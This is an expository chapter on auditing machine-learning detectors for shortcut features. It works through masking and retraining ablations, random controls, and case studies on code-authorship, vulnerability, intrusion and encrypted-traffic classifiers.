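*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument for retraining. (The permutation paper is by Giles Hooker.) Its aim was to compare attribution methods for image models. The usual test deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. Like descriptive accuracy, this test could not show whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the altered inputs were unlike the training data.

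Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top fraction in each picture, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures, and repeat this five times because training runs differ.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test pictures.

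On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard network reached 76.68% accuracy, but it fell to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test pictures. A network trained on pictures with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Masking without retraining would have made it look as if nearly all the useful information was gone.

They also built an artificial dataset in which the right answer was available. Each sample has 16 features,

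*x* = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + *ε*/10

and the label depends only on whether *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of **a** are non-zero, so the other twelve features contain no information about *z*. Removing those twelve first quickly lowered the accuracy of the original linear model. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all twelve had gone and the removal reached the informative four.

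The fall in accuracy without retraining shows that the original model depended on the twelve features, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as a false result. All 16 features contain the same noise *η*, so a linear model can use the twelve to subtract noise from the other four. Retraining showed only that a new model could do without the twelve.

Surprisingly, in the ROAR experiments, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients or integrated gradients hurt retrained accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Integrated gradients ranked best in the comparison by Warnecke and colleagues, which masked features without retraining. Photographs have many redundant pixels, so the ROAR result may not carry over to a detector with 80 named features, but it is a good reason to include a control that removes random features.

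ROAR removes different pixels from each picture, so the pattern of blanks can itself reveal the class. An auditor testing for a shortcut avoids this problem by removing the same named features from every sample.

### A control with equally many random features

Removing almost any set of features lowers a detector's performance, so the auditor needs a baseline for judging the drop caused by removing the suspects. The auditor draws random sets of the same size from outside the suspect list, removes each with the same replacement rule, and checks whether removing the suspects causes a larger drop. If the suspects were no different from other features, there would be a one in 20 chance of their drop exceeding those of all 19 random sets. Masking takes little enough compute to test hundreds of sets. Retraining on 19 sets with five seeds each means training 95 models, so an auditor with a large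 network may have to settle for fewer.

The random sets should resemble the suspects in structure as well as size. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed random parts of bird photographs and retrained the model. With half of each picture gone, accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Both choices were random, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area. Similarly, the right control for the 58 unused bytes in a Windows program's DOS header is other runs of 58 adjacent bytes. Scattered bytes would be too weak a control and would make the header look more important than it is.

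Song and colleagues also found that blurring an attribution map, which adds no information about the model, improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A better ROAR result is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method is more accurate.

### Reading the results together

In the table, a "large" fall is one that clearly exceeds the falls from the random sets.

| Test-time masking | Retraining ablation | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
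|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Large fall | The detector relied on the feature, and the remaining features can't replace it. | Whether the feature is an artifact or a real sign of an attack |
| Large fall | Little or no fall | The detector relied on the feature, but the data offers other ways to the same score. | Whether those are genuine signals or other shortcuts |
| Little or no fall | Little or no fall | The score does not depend on this feature alone. | Whether it depends on a group that includes the feature |
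| Little or no fall | Large fall | The results conflict. | Whether the replacement value or the performance measure hid a fall, or the training runs varied too much |
| Any result | Rise | The feature hurt performance on this test set. | Whether detection improved for every type of attack |

No row can show that a feature is an artifact, because removing a genuine sign of an attack also lowers the score.

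The retraining column alone is weak evidence about the original detector. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original model very likely used the removed inputs. This inference is reasonable for inputs that an attribution method has already ranked highly. But if an auditor suspects a feature only because of how the data was collected, they should try masking it before retraining.

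The Internet-of-Things benchmark that Roy and Minu audited has an example of the last row. With the machine identifiers already gone, removing port numbers and application details raised the average macro-F1 of boosted trees by about 4.5 points, although the scores varied too much between splits to be sure of the rise. But recall on DNS beaconing (malware that contacts its operator through domain-name lookups) fell from 27.78% to zero. The removed features may have been a shortcut to the beaconing traffic or the only real evidence of it, and the score alone doesn't establish which.

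### Unused templates in authorship attribution

Authorship attribution identifies the programmer who wrote a piece of source code. In their survey of machine learning pitfalls, Arp and colleagues tested two published methods on 1,632 C++ files from Google Code Jam 2017, a programming contest. The files came from 204 authors who had all solved the same eight challenges, so a classifier could not recognise authors by the problems they worked on.

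The contest rewards speed, however, so many participants paste a personal template of helper code into every solution, even when the solution doesn't need it. Comparing each author's files showed that most authors reused code this way. Unused template code identifies the author almost like a signature, but it is an artifact of the contest, since programmers rarely leave the same unused block in all their ordinary work.

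Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that finds and deletes unused code, and ran three experiments with each method:

1. They trained and tested on the original files, as a baseline.
2. They deleted unused code from the test files only. Accuracy fell by 48% for both methods.
3. They deleted it from the training files too and trained new models. Accuracy was 6% below the baseline for one method and 7% below it for the other.

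This is the second row of the table. The original models relied heavily on the templates, but the remaining code was nearly enough to identify the authors on this dataset. Running only the third experiment would have made the templates look unimportant.

Part of the 48% may come from the altered files being unlike anything in the training data, as with the blanked photographs. Deleting random code as a control would be hard because it would break the programs. A cleaner test would replace each file's template with another author's, so the files would still look like normal contest entries. If the classifier then attributed the files to the templates' owners, that would clearly show that it relies on the templates.

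Arp and colleagues call the result after retraining encouraging because the new models had to use features that identify authors more reliably. This is plausible, but the tool deleted only unused code. If an author pasted a personal input routine into all eight solutions and called it in each, the routine would have stayed in. Whether the routine counts as style or as another shortcut depends on the objective, since it would help link two contest entries but probably wouldn't help identify the author of code written at work.

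### Zeroed addresses in encrypted traffic

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, ran the same pair of ablations on encrypted traffic classifiers, which identify the kind of software that produced a connection without decrypting it. Three pretrained neural networks read raw packet bytes, including the IP addresses. Yu and colleagues set the addresses to zero in the test data only, or in both the training and test data. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

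| Model and dataset | Original addresses | Zeroed in test data only | Zeroed in training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC on USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba on USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| ET-BERT on CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |

YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 and 13 points under masking and recovered them fully after retraining. Yu and colleagues infer that the loss came largely from the mismatch between training and test data. The recovery doesn't establish that, because a model that had relied on addresses would recover just as well if the data contained proxies for them.

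In another experiment, they changed only the test data, giving each connection new addresses instead of zeros. These addresses look normal but no longer identify a machine across connections. YaTC still fell to 89.0% and NetMamba to 88.2%. Most of the loss remained without the unusual zeros, so the models probably did use the addresses.

ET-BERT still had a gap of 47.1 points after retraining. The addresses may have carried information that nothing else in a packet could replace, or the zeros may have conflicted with what the network learned in pretraining. ET-BERT read single packets from a different dataset, while the other two read the first five packets of a connection, so the comparison does not show that ET-BERT is more prone to shortcuts.

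The study also has evidence on whether the replacement signals are genuine. Yu and colleagues varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and the test data. Accuracy was 33.3 points higher for a linear model and 32.1 points higher for ET-BERT when all the addresses were shared than when none were. After they masked hardware addresses, packet numbers, IP addresses and ports, and retrained, ET-BERT still gained about 8 points from the overlap. Something else in the packets must therefore identify the machine or its surroundings.

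On USTC-TFC, keeping all connections started by one machine on the same side of the split lowered YaTC's score from 99.1% to 75.2% and NetMamba's from 98.7% to 75.4%. So if a detector fully regains its score after addresses are zeroed, that is poor evidence that it would work on new machines. Testing models trained on zeroed addresses under this stricter split would show how much of the recovered score comes from other traces of the same machines.

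### Keeping only the suspects

The result of a keep-only test can differ sharply from that of a removal.

Tolay, for example, examined the feature Number in a dataset of Internet-of-Things traffic. Its median was 10 for benign traffic and 100 for attacks. The greatest difference between the two classes' cumulative distributions was 0.939, so the best single threshold would classify about (1 + 0.939)/2 = 97% of the traffic correctly if the classes were equally large. XGBoost with all 39 features classified 98.4% of a balanced test set correctly. But when Tolay retrained XGBoost without Number, its F1 score on that test set fell by only 0.000028.

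Number alone is nearly enough for detection, but the detector also works without it. Tolay concludes that the detector's effectiveness does not materially depend on Number alone. This is true of what XGBoost can achieve on the data, but the original model may still have relied heavily on Number, as its built-in importance scores suggest. Masking Number in the test data would show whether it did. The round medians also look more like a setting of the software that prepared the data than a property of attacks. If so, the features that replaced Number are equally suspect, particularly any that the software computed over the same batches of packets.

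The traffic study by Yu and colleagues used a linear model to compare several measures for each packet field. On CSTNET-TLS 1.3, the source address was among the top five fields in 11 of 12 importance rankings, and removing it lowered performance by 22.4 points after retraining. The destination address was in the top five in 8 of 12, but removing it did not lower performance. On another dataset, ISCXVPN, the performance of a model using only the destination port fell by 48 points when all packets of a connection had to be on the same side of the train-test split. Removing the port from the full model lowered performance by 0.1 points. The result of keeping only a suspect feature therefore depends heavily on the split, and the auditor should repeat the test with a split that separates connections, machines or recording days.

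Keep-only tests need a random control as much as removal tests do. Hooker and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on a random 10% of pixels, and it kept 83% of its original accuracy, so a good score from 10% of the inputs wouldn't show that those inputs are special. They also tried a version of ROAR that keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, but it hardly distinguished between attribution methods because almost any selection worked about equally well.

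### VulDeePecker from start to finish

Arp and colleagues audited VulDeePecker, the vulnerability detector from the 2019 comparison of attribution methods, on 39,757 code snippets concerning memory buffers. Of these, 10,444 (26%) were labeled "vulnerable". A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and writing past its end is a common vulnerability.

They first read a random selection of snippets and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted the sizes of all character buffers that the snippets initialise.

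| Buffer size | Occurrences | In snippets without a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

About 74% of all snippets have no vulnerability. The share is clearly higher among snippets with sizes 32, 128 or 1,024, although nothing about these sizes makes code safe. Together, these sizes occur only 242 times. Size 100 is far more frequent, but the share of safe snippets there differs from the overall rate by only six percentage points. The data therefore contain an artifact, but it is too small to explain the network's performance.

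Next, Arp and colleagues trained the network and used LRP to compute attributions for every training snippet. VulDeePecker's preprocessing cuts each snippet to 50 tokens (words and symbols) and replaces names and numbers with placeholders such as VAR0 and INT1. The table gives the share of snippets in which each token was among the ten most relevant.

| Token | Share of snippets | Token | Share of snippets |
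|---|---|---|---|
| INT1 | 70.8% | char | 38.8% |
| ( | 61.1% | ] | 32.1% |
| * | 47.2% | + | 31.1% |
| INT2 | 45.7% | VAR0 | 28.7% |
| INT0 | 38.8% | , | 26.0% |

Arp and colleagues note that brackets and commas are common in both classes, and that the INT placeholders often stand for buffer sizes. They conclude that the network relies on combinations of artifacts.

The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A token that occurs often has more chances to reach the top ten. If a 50-token snippet contains four opening brackets, a random choice of ten tokens includes at least one of them 60% of the time, almost the figure in the table. The list needs a comparison with random rankings. Code that handles buffers also consists of pointers, array brackets and sizes, so a detector that had learned what causes buffer overflows might well rank them highly too.

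Preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders, so the network cannot distinguish a buffer of size 32 from one of size 100. This mostly hides the artifact that the counts revealed, and the network can use only the presence and position of numbers. An auditor who counts features in the raw data should therefore repeat the counts on the input that the model receives.

In the last step, Arp and colleagues turned to simpler models for comparison. They trained a linear support vector machine on 3-grams (runs of three consecutive tokens) and used an automatic tool to build an ensemble of standard models. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random vulnerable snippet above a random safe one.

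| Model | Parameters | AUC | Vulnerable snippets found at 2.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Linear model on 3-grams | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |
| Automatically built ensemble | 850,000 | 0.982 | 89.4% |

The linear model has 18 times fewer parameters than the network, yet it misses only 37 of every 1,000 vulnerable snippets, while the network misses 182. Its input records which three-token sequences occur but not how they are arranged. High scores on this dataset therefore don't require following a value from the line that sets a buffer's size to the line that fills it. Arp and colleagues think the network probably just combines special tokens too. That inference is reasonable, but the linear model's success doesn't prove it.

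The preprocessing gives a separate reason to suspect a shortcut. Cutting a snippet to 50 tokens can remove the line that sets the length of a string, and the placeholders hide whether a string fits its buffer. For some snippets, what remains is not enough to tell whether the code is vulnerable. A model that classifies such a snippet correctly must be using something other than the vulnerability.

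The audit contains no ablation. Replacing every INT placeholder with a single token, first in the test data and then in the training data as well, would directly test the suspicion about numbers.

### Word counts on later vulnerability benchmarks

VulDeePecker is an early system, and later work used larger datasets of whole functions from real software. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found signs of the same problem in these datasets. They trained gradient-boosted trees using only the number of times each word occurs in a function, which discards all order and structure. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

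The table compares their F1 scores with those of the best published models they found, and with two reference scores derived from their data. One is for a rule that calls every function vulnerable. The other is for a hypothetical perfect detector, which would lose points because many labels are wrong. When Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset, only 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul were vulnerable.

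| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | Rule "always vulnerable" | Word counts | Best published model | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The results for the three datasets differ more than the paper's summary suggests. On Devign, word counts score 0.62 and the best model scores 0.68, but calling every function vulnerable scores higher than word counts, so accuracy is more informative there. Word counts reach 63% accuracy, against 52% for calling every function safe and 68% for the best model, so word counts alone achieve most of the best model's small advantage over guessing. On DiverseVul, word counts barely beat the trivial rule, and the keep-only test gives no sign of a shortcut based on them.

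Label errors are a serious problem in BigVul. A perfect detector would flag only the 39% of "vulnerable" functions that truly are, so its F1 score would be about 0.56 even with no false alarms. The sample of 100 leaves a margin of about ten points on the 39%, so the F1 score could be as high as 0.66. A word-count model and the best published model both score far above that. Unless the published test sets had much cleaner labels than the sample, these models must be predicting how the dataset's builders assigned labels rather than which functions are vulnerable.

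### A shortcut or only an easy task?

A simple model that performs well doesn't prove there is a shortcut, and neither does a small surrogate tree from Trustee, because the task may be easy. For example, a simple rule based on packet frequency beat the neural intrusion detector Kitsune. This shows that the recorded attack was easy to detect, but not whether real attacks would be.

Risse and colleagues try to rule out the possibility that detectors score highly because the task is easy. They check whether a function's own code is enough to tell if it is vulnerable. None of the 151 truly vulnerable functions in their samples could be recognised with certainty this way. For example, a function that divides by one of its arguments is vulnerable only if some caller can pass zero. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, they could also invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.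 They conclude that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores, but concede that they have not proved what the best models use.

The argument is strong against near-perfect scores and weaker against modest ones. A function that copies input without checking its length is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks, even when you need to see the callers to know for certain. A detector could use such signs to score well above chance without any shortcut, but it could not reach 0.96 on functions whose own code doesn't determine whether they are vulnerable.

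When a detector's input could contain the answer, the auditor has to judge whether the simple model's features are relevant to the detector's objective. A rule that checks whether a file imports encryption functions may be a crude but legitimate way to detect ransomware, whereas an equally accurate rule based on the compiler's version is a shortcut. When the features are ambiguous, as word counts and packet rates are, the best test is to run the simple model on data that someone else collected. It should stay accurate there if the task is easy and fail if it relied on a shortcut.

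The auditor also has to check whether the detector follows the same rule as the simple model, and comparing their mistakes is an easy way to begin. Suppose the simple model is wrong on 10% of the test samples and the detector on 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.5% of samples. If the detector mostly follows the simple model's rule, the overlap will be closer to 5%. Because some samples are hard for any model, some overlap is normal, and the auditor still needs to follow up a large overlap by masking the suspected features in the detector's own test data.

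## Audits of intrusion detectors and traffic classifiers

Besides blanking out a feature, an auditor working with network traffic can edit the recorded packets or rerun an attack in a slightly different way, then check whether the detector still recognises it. Jacobs and colleagues audited several published models this way in 2022. For each model, they looked for a shortcut in the small decision tree that Trustee produced, then ran the model on altered or new traffic.

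### VPN traffic and the format of the recording

One of these models is a convolutional neural network that classifies traffic by whether it passed through a virtual private network (VPN), which carries a user's traffic in an encrypted tunnel. Its features are the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. The data came from ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a public dataset from 2016. The network's developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for both VPN and non-VPN traffic.

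Trustee matched all of the network's decisions on the test data with a tree of only three splits. The split on byte 49 reproduced nearly all of these decisions, and the splits on bytes 43 and 47 corrected about 2% of the samples. When Jacobs and colleagues looked up these bytes, they found that every non-VPN recording contained Ethernet headers, which hold the hardware addresses of machines on the local network, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore held different information in the two classes.

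| Byte | VPN session without Ethernet header | Non-VPN session |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | part of the packet's length | fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | part of the fragment offset | second byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | transport protocol: 6 for TCP, 17 for UDP | fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |

The paper's text swaps the two meanings of byte 47. The main split tests whether byte 49 is at most 17, which is true of both protocol numbers but few hardware addresses. The tree needed another split because the addresses of two laboratory machines happened to have 13 and 2 in that position.

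Jacobs and colleagues replaced the three bytes in VPN sessions with values typical of non-VPN sessions. If the network followed the same rules as the tree, it would misclassify every altered session. They then altered longer runs of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
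| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, so the tree does not fully explain how the network classifies traffic, despite its perfect fidelity. The missing Ethernet header shifts every later header byte, so many byte positions separate the classes. The network could use all of these positions, although three were enough for the tree. Measuring fidelity on the original data could not reveal this, because the shifted bytes always changed together there.

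The longer runs support the wider claim that the network had learned a shortcut. The best evidence is that F1 was 0.856 when only bytes 32 to 63 were altered and 0.734 when bytes 0 to 31 were altered as well. Those first 32 bytes hold the format of the recording file and the time of the first packet, not network traffic. Byte 23 records whether the file has Ethernet headers. In the paper's two sample sessions, it is 1 for the non-VPN session and 101, the code for a file without Ethernet headers, for the VPN session.

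The fall to 0.398 is larger but harder to interpret. The first 128 bytes can extend past the first packet's headers, so some of them may be relevant to the task, and the random values themselves may also have caused errors. The averages fit a network that puts nearly every session in one class better than they fit a coin flip, the comparison Jacobs and colleagues make. Altering other runs of 128 bytes would have been a useful control. Removing the file metadata and Ethernet headers from all sessions and retraining would show how much the network could learn without this artifact.

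### Ports and Heartbleed in CIC-IDS-2017

CIC-IDS-2017 is a public laboratory dataset with benign traffic, 13 attacks and 78 precomputed flow features. Several papers had reported average precision and recall above 99% on it, and Jacobs and colleagues got similar results with a random forest. The classes differed greatly in size, and the test data had only three flows of one attack, Heartbleed. Jacobs and colleagues therefore duplicated flows from the rare classes until all the training classes were the same size, retrained the forest and applied Trustee to it.

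The full tree had 899 nodes. Its three largest branches gave these rules:

- The flow is Heartbleed if the largest packet from the server exceeds about 12,000 bytes.
- Otherwise, it is password guessing against a file-transfer (FTP) server if the destination port is 21 or lower.
- It is password guessing against a remote-login (SSH) server if the destination port is 22.

Ports 21 and 22 are the standard ports for FTP and SSH, so they identify the service a flow is for, not whether the flow is an attack. Jacobs and colleagues call the port rules a likely shortcut but did not test them. Balancing the classes probably made the forest more likely to learn these rules, because it reduced all benign traffic to one fourteenth of the training data and made legitimate FTP logins very rare. A simple test would be to run the forest on ordinary FTP and SSH logins and count the false alarms.

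The Heartbleed rule is less clearly a shortcut. Heartbleed was a flaw in a widely used encryption library. An attacker sent a short "heartbeat" message that claimed to be much longer, and the server replied with that many bytes from its memory. A very large reply is a direct result of the attack. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed the reply-size feature, the total time between the server's packets still separated Heartbleed almost perfectly. The dataset's creators had kept the connection open between heartbeat messages when they recorded the attack, so the gaps added up to a large total. A real attacker could instead close the connection after each reply.

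They tested whether this mattered by generating 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the original attack tool and the same packet sizes, but closing the connection once the server had leaked data. The forest classified none of them as Heartbleed, and its F1 score for that class fell from 1 to 0.

This also contradicts the tree, because the largest packets were about as large as before and the first rule should have caught the new flows. As with the VPN network, a tree with high fidelity (0.99) on the original data failed to predict the model's behaviour when features that had always occurred together no longer did. The forest combines many trees, and most of them probably relied on other features of the long connections.

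The experiment does not identify those features, because closing a connection early changes its duration, packet count, total bytes and gaps all at once. It also lacks a control in which the new attacks leave the connection open, so some other difference between the two laboratories could have caused the failure. The training data held only about nine original Heartbleed flows, and duplicating them added no variety, so even a model without a shortcut might have missed the new version.

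### Packet bits and a test on a campus network

Another audit examined nPrintML, which turns every bit of a packet's headers into a feature. Each feature is the bit's value, 1 or 0, or −1 if the bit is missing. The first five packets of a flow give 4,480 features, and an automatic tool then chooses and trains a model. On CIC-IDS-2017, nPrintML reached an F1 score of 0.999.

The first splits in Trustee's decision tree used bits of the time-to-live field, which depends on the sender's operating system and the route to the recording point. In the laboratory, the attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic came from inside, so the field separated attacks from benign traffic. Retraining without this field and other prominent ones barely lowered the score.

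Jacobs and colleagues then ran the model on about 12 hours of traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara. They labelled the traffic using alerts from Suricata, an established intrusion detection system.

| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (no alert) | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

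A campus network differs from the laboratory in many ways, so a poor score alone is not evidence of any particular shortcut. The port scans are more informative because the tree suggested a specific rule for them. In nPrintML's version of the data, most port scans had only one packet, so all the features of the second packet were −1 and the model could recognise a scan by the missing packet. Most of the campus scans had a second packet, which the attacker sends to cancel the connection, and the model missed most of them.

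The denial-of-service flows also support this explanation. If the scores cover all 4,047 flows, a precision of 0.120 implies that the model labelled about 1,630 flows as port scans, and at least 1,170 of those were denial-of-service attempts. Such attacks often send single packets, so a rule based on a missing second packet would produce this mistake. According to the paper's text, the model labelled most of the traffic as benign and only a few flows as port scans, which doesn't fit the paper's own figures. Deleting the second packet from the campus scans and rerunning the model would test the explanation directly.

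### Kitsune and the packet rate

Kitsune, an anomaly detector from 2018, trains only on benign traffic. It computes 115 statistics for each packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. Another autoencoder combines their results. Traffic unlike the training data is hard to reproduce, so the last autoencoder's error serves as the anomaly score.

One of its test recordings shows an infection with Mirai, malware that takes over household devices and uses them for attacks. The network had three computers and nine Internet-of-Things devices. When Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets sent every ten seconds, the start of the attack after 74 minutes was obvious. All benign activity also seemed to stop at that moment, which suggests somebody had merged separate recordings.

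They then tried to detect the attack from the packet rate alone, using the boxplot method, a textbook way to find outliers. It takes the quartiles *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ of the packet rate in benign traffic and accepts rates between

*Q*₁ − 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) and *Q*₃ + 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

Every packet in a ten-second window with a rate outside these limits counts as malicious.

| Detector | AUC | Malicious packets found at 0.1% false alarms | Found with no false alarms |
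|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet rate alone | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Arp and colleagues stress that the boxplot rule might not detect Mirai in a real network, and that Kitsune may well detect other attacks. The comparison shows that results on this recording can't justify Kitsune's complexity, but not whether Kitsune itself relies on the packet rate.

Jacobs and colleagues examined that question with Trustee. The full decision tree it extracted had a fidelity of 0.99 (R²), and pruning the tree to three branches lowered this to 0.94. Both remaining splits used packet counts for a single device, one over about a minute and the other over 1.5 seconds. The attack traffic had about six times as many packets per second as the benign traffic, largely because infected devices flooded the network with requests for other devices' addresses.

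They next spread these requests out in time, without changing the order of the packets, to keep the rate below limits drawn at random from 10–50, 30–70 or 50–90 packets per second. Kitsune's anomaly scores fell as the attack slowed, eventually reaching the range for benign traffic. The tree's prediction was right in this case, and the test is good evidence that Kitsune's response to this attack depends on its volume.

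This is a shortcut if the detector is meant to recognise infected devices, which may scan slowly, but not if it is only meant to catch floods.

Kumar and Thing (2024) repeated the analysis while evaluating how well deep-learning intrusion detectors can be explained, and got a less clear result. Their full tree had 133,377 nodes and a fidelity of only 0.786, which fell to 0.697 with three branches. Its top features were two correlations between packet sizes and one packet count. The results may differ because Jacobs and colleagues gave Trustee a balanced selection of 300,000 packets, while the later study appears to have sampled the unbalanced recording.

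Kumar and Thing also ran KernelSHAP on 1,000 packets, and the three highest-ranked features were all packet counts. This supports the volume explanation, yet they conclude that Trustee and SHAP conflict. They measured agreement as the share of features on a path through Trustee's tree that SHAP also ranked highly. They report an average of 0.167 for Kitsune, but the three scores they list for separate groups of packets (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.37. The measure also counts only exact matches. Kitsune computes the same 23 statistics over five time windows, so a packet count over ten seconds and one over a minute count as a disagreement.

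They applied the same tests to three other detectors. For two of them, HorusEye and HELAD, the trees had a fidelity of zero or below, meaning they predicted the scores no better than a constant would. Slowing the attack lowered HorusEye's scores, though less than Kitsune's, and hardly changed HELAD's. The third detector, ENIDrift, showed no clear pattern. An auditor can therefore test for dependence on the packet rate even when no surrogate approximates the model well.

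### Masking header fields in encrypted traffic

Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) later returned to the ISCX VPN dataset with more systematic ablations in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*. They trained a convolutional network to identify which application sent a packet, using 600 bytes from the start of the IP header with the IP addresses masked. They then masked the ports and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which track how much data each side has sent and received.

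| Model | Fields masked besides the IP addresses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 93.6% |
| Original network | sequence and acknowledgement numbers, in the test data | 87.9% |
| Original network | the same and ports, in the test data | 50.2% |
| Retrained network | the same and ports, in training and test data | 91.1% |
| Boosted trees given only ports and sequence number | does not apply | 93.3% |

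The original network relied heavily on these fields, but a new network did nearly as well without them. In the keep-only test in the last row, three header values gave almost the same accuracy as 600 bytes.

Much of this is probably due to how the data was split. A computer usually picks its own port and first sequence number roughly at random for each connection, so these values can reveal the application only if other packets from the same connection were in the training data. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that many studies create this problem by splitting packets at random. They also found that 87% of the combinations of ports and protocol in the dataset occur in only one application. Most combinations would be unique anyway if computers chose ports at random from tens of thousands, but this matters when packets from one connection are in both the training and test data.

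The retrained network's 91.1% could have the same cause, because other fields also identify a connection. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of encrypted traffic classifiers, sort the risky fields into three groups:

- Addresses, ports and the server name can give away the label itself. A browser often sends the server name unencrypted at the start of a connection, and dataset builders often use it to label the traffic. A model that reads more than about the first 700 bytes of a connection will usually see it.
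- The packet identification number, the header checksum and the TCP sequence numbers depend on random starting values and change gradually. Their leading digits can therefore identify a connection. They become a problem when one connection supplies several samples.
- TCP timestamps and the TCP window size (how much data a machine is ready to receive) reflect when the recording took place and how busy the network was.

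None of the classifiers that Wickramasinghe and colleagues surveyed masked the second or third group. Masking the addresses does not fully hide them if the checksum remains, because the sender computes the checksum partly from the addresses. The team also ran 348 experiments that hid features from recent classifiers, and they conclude that careless choices of input lead to overfitting.

They also found that 98.9% of the sessions in ISCX VPN were not encrypted, which raises another doubt about studies that use the dataset to test classifiers of encrypted traffic. Because this is a share of sessions rather than bytes, a brief exchange counts as much as a long download. One of the most common destination ports in the dataset is 5355, which computers use to look up names on the local network. These lookups probably account for some of the unencrypted sessions and reveal little about the application.

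### Ranking suspicious fields without a model

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for suspects in the data before training any classifier. Their tool, BiasSeeker, extracts all the header fields it can and ranks them by adjusted mutual information with the label:

AMI(*X*, *Y*) = (*I*(*X*; *Y*) − *E*[*I*]) / (max{*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)} − *E*[*I*])

*I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount of information that field *X* gives about label *Y*, and *E*[*I*] is the amount expected by chance. *H* is the entropy, which is larger when a field has many equally common values. An expert then reviews the highest-ranked fields and decides which are unrelated to the task.

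Across 19 datasets of VPN, malware and application traffic, IP addresses and ports consistently ranked among the most important features. Among the other fields, hardware addresses and the TCP window size mattered more for malware, while sequence numbers and timestamps mattered more for applications.

A low rank is weak evidence that a field is harmless. Wang and colleagues argue that a shortcut must share some information with the label, so it should appear near the top of the ranking, but the amount shared may be small. The formula also lowers the scores of fields with many values. Suppose there are 16 equally common classes, so that *H*(*Y*) is 4 bits, and ignore the chance term. A field with 4,096 equally common values, each found in only one class, identifies the class perfectly but gets an AMI of 4/12 = 0.33. A field with four values that only narrows the choice to four classes gets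 2/4 = 0.5. Fields that are useful only in combination can score zero.

They ablated the suspected shortcuts on six of the datasets, using the pretrained network NetMamba and a decision tree. They appear to have altered the training data as well as the test data. The table gives NetMamba's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | All fields | Addresses and ports set to zero | Server name set to zero |
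|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | applications | 94.72 | 92.13 | 92.94 |
| CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | applications | 98.91 | 97.33 | 98.62 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | VPN | 88.47 | 83.14 | 88.58 |
| SurfsharkVPN | VPN | 96.19 | 94.05 | 97.76 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | malware | 97.99 | 96.56 | 98.40 |
| Ransomware | malware | 39.05 | 28.71 | 37.85 |

Removing addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets, but by only one to five points on five of them. Removing the server name raised NetMamba's accuracy on three datasets, although Wang and colleagues say that this also lowered accuracy consistently.

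The effect of a field could depend strongly on the model. Setting the sequence and acknowledgement numbers to zero lowered NetMamba's performance on SurfsharkVPN by 10.5 points, but the decision tree's by only 1.4. A ranking computed from the data alone can't predict this difference, because it is the same for both models.

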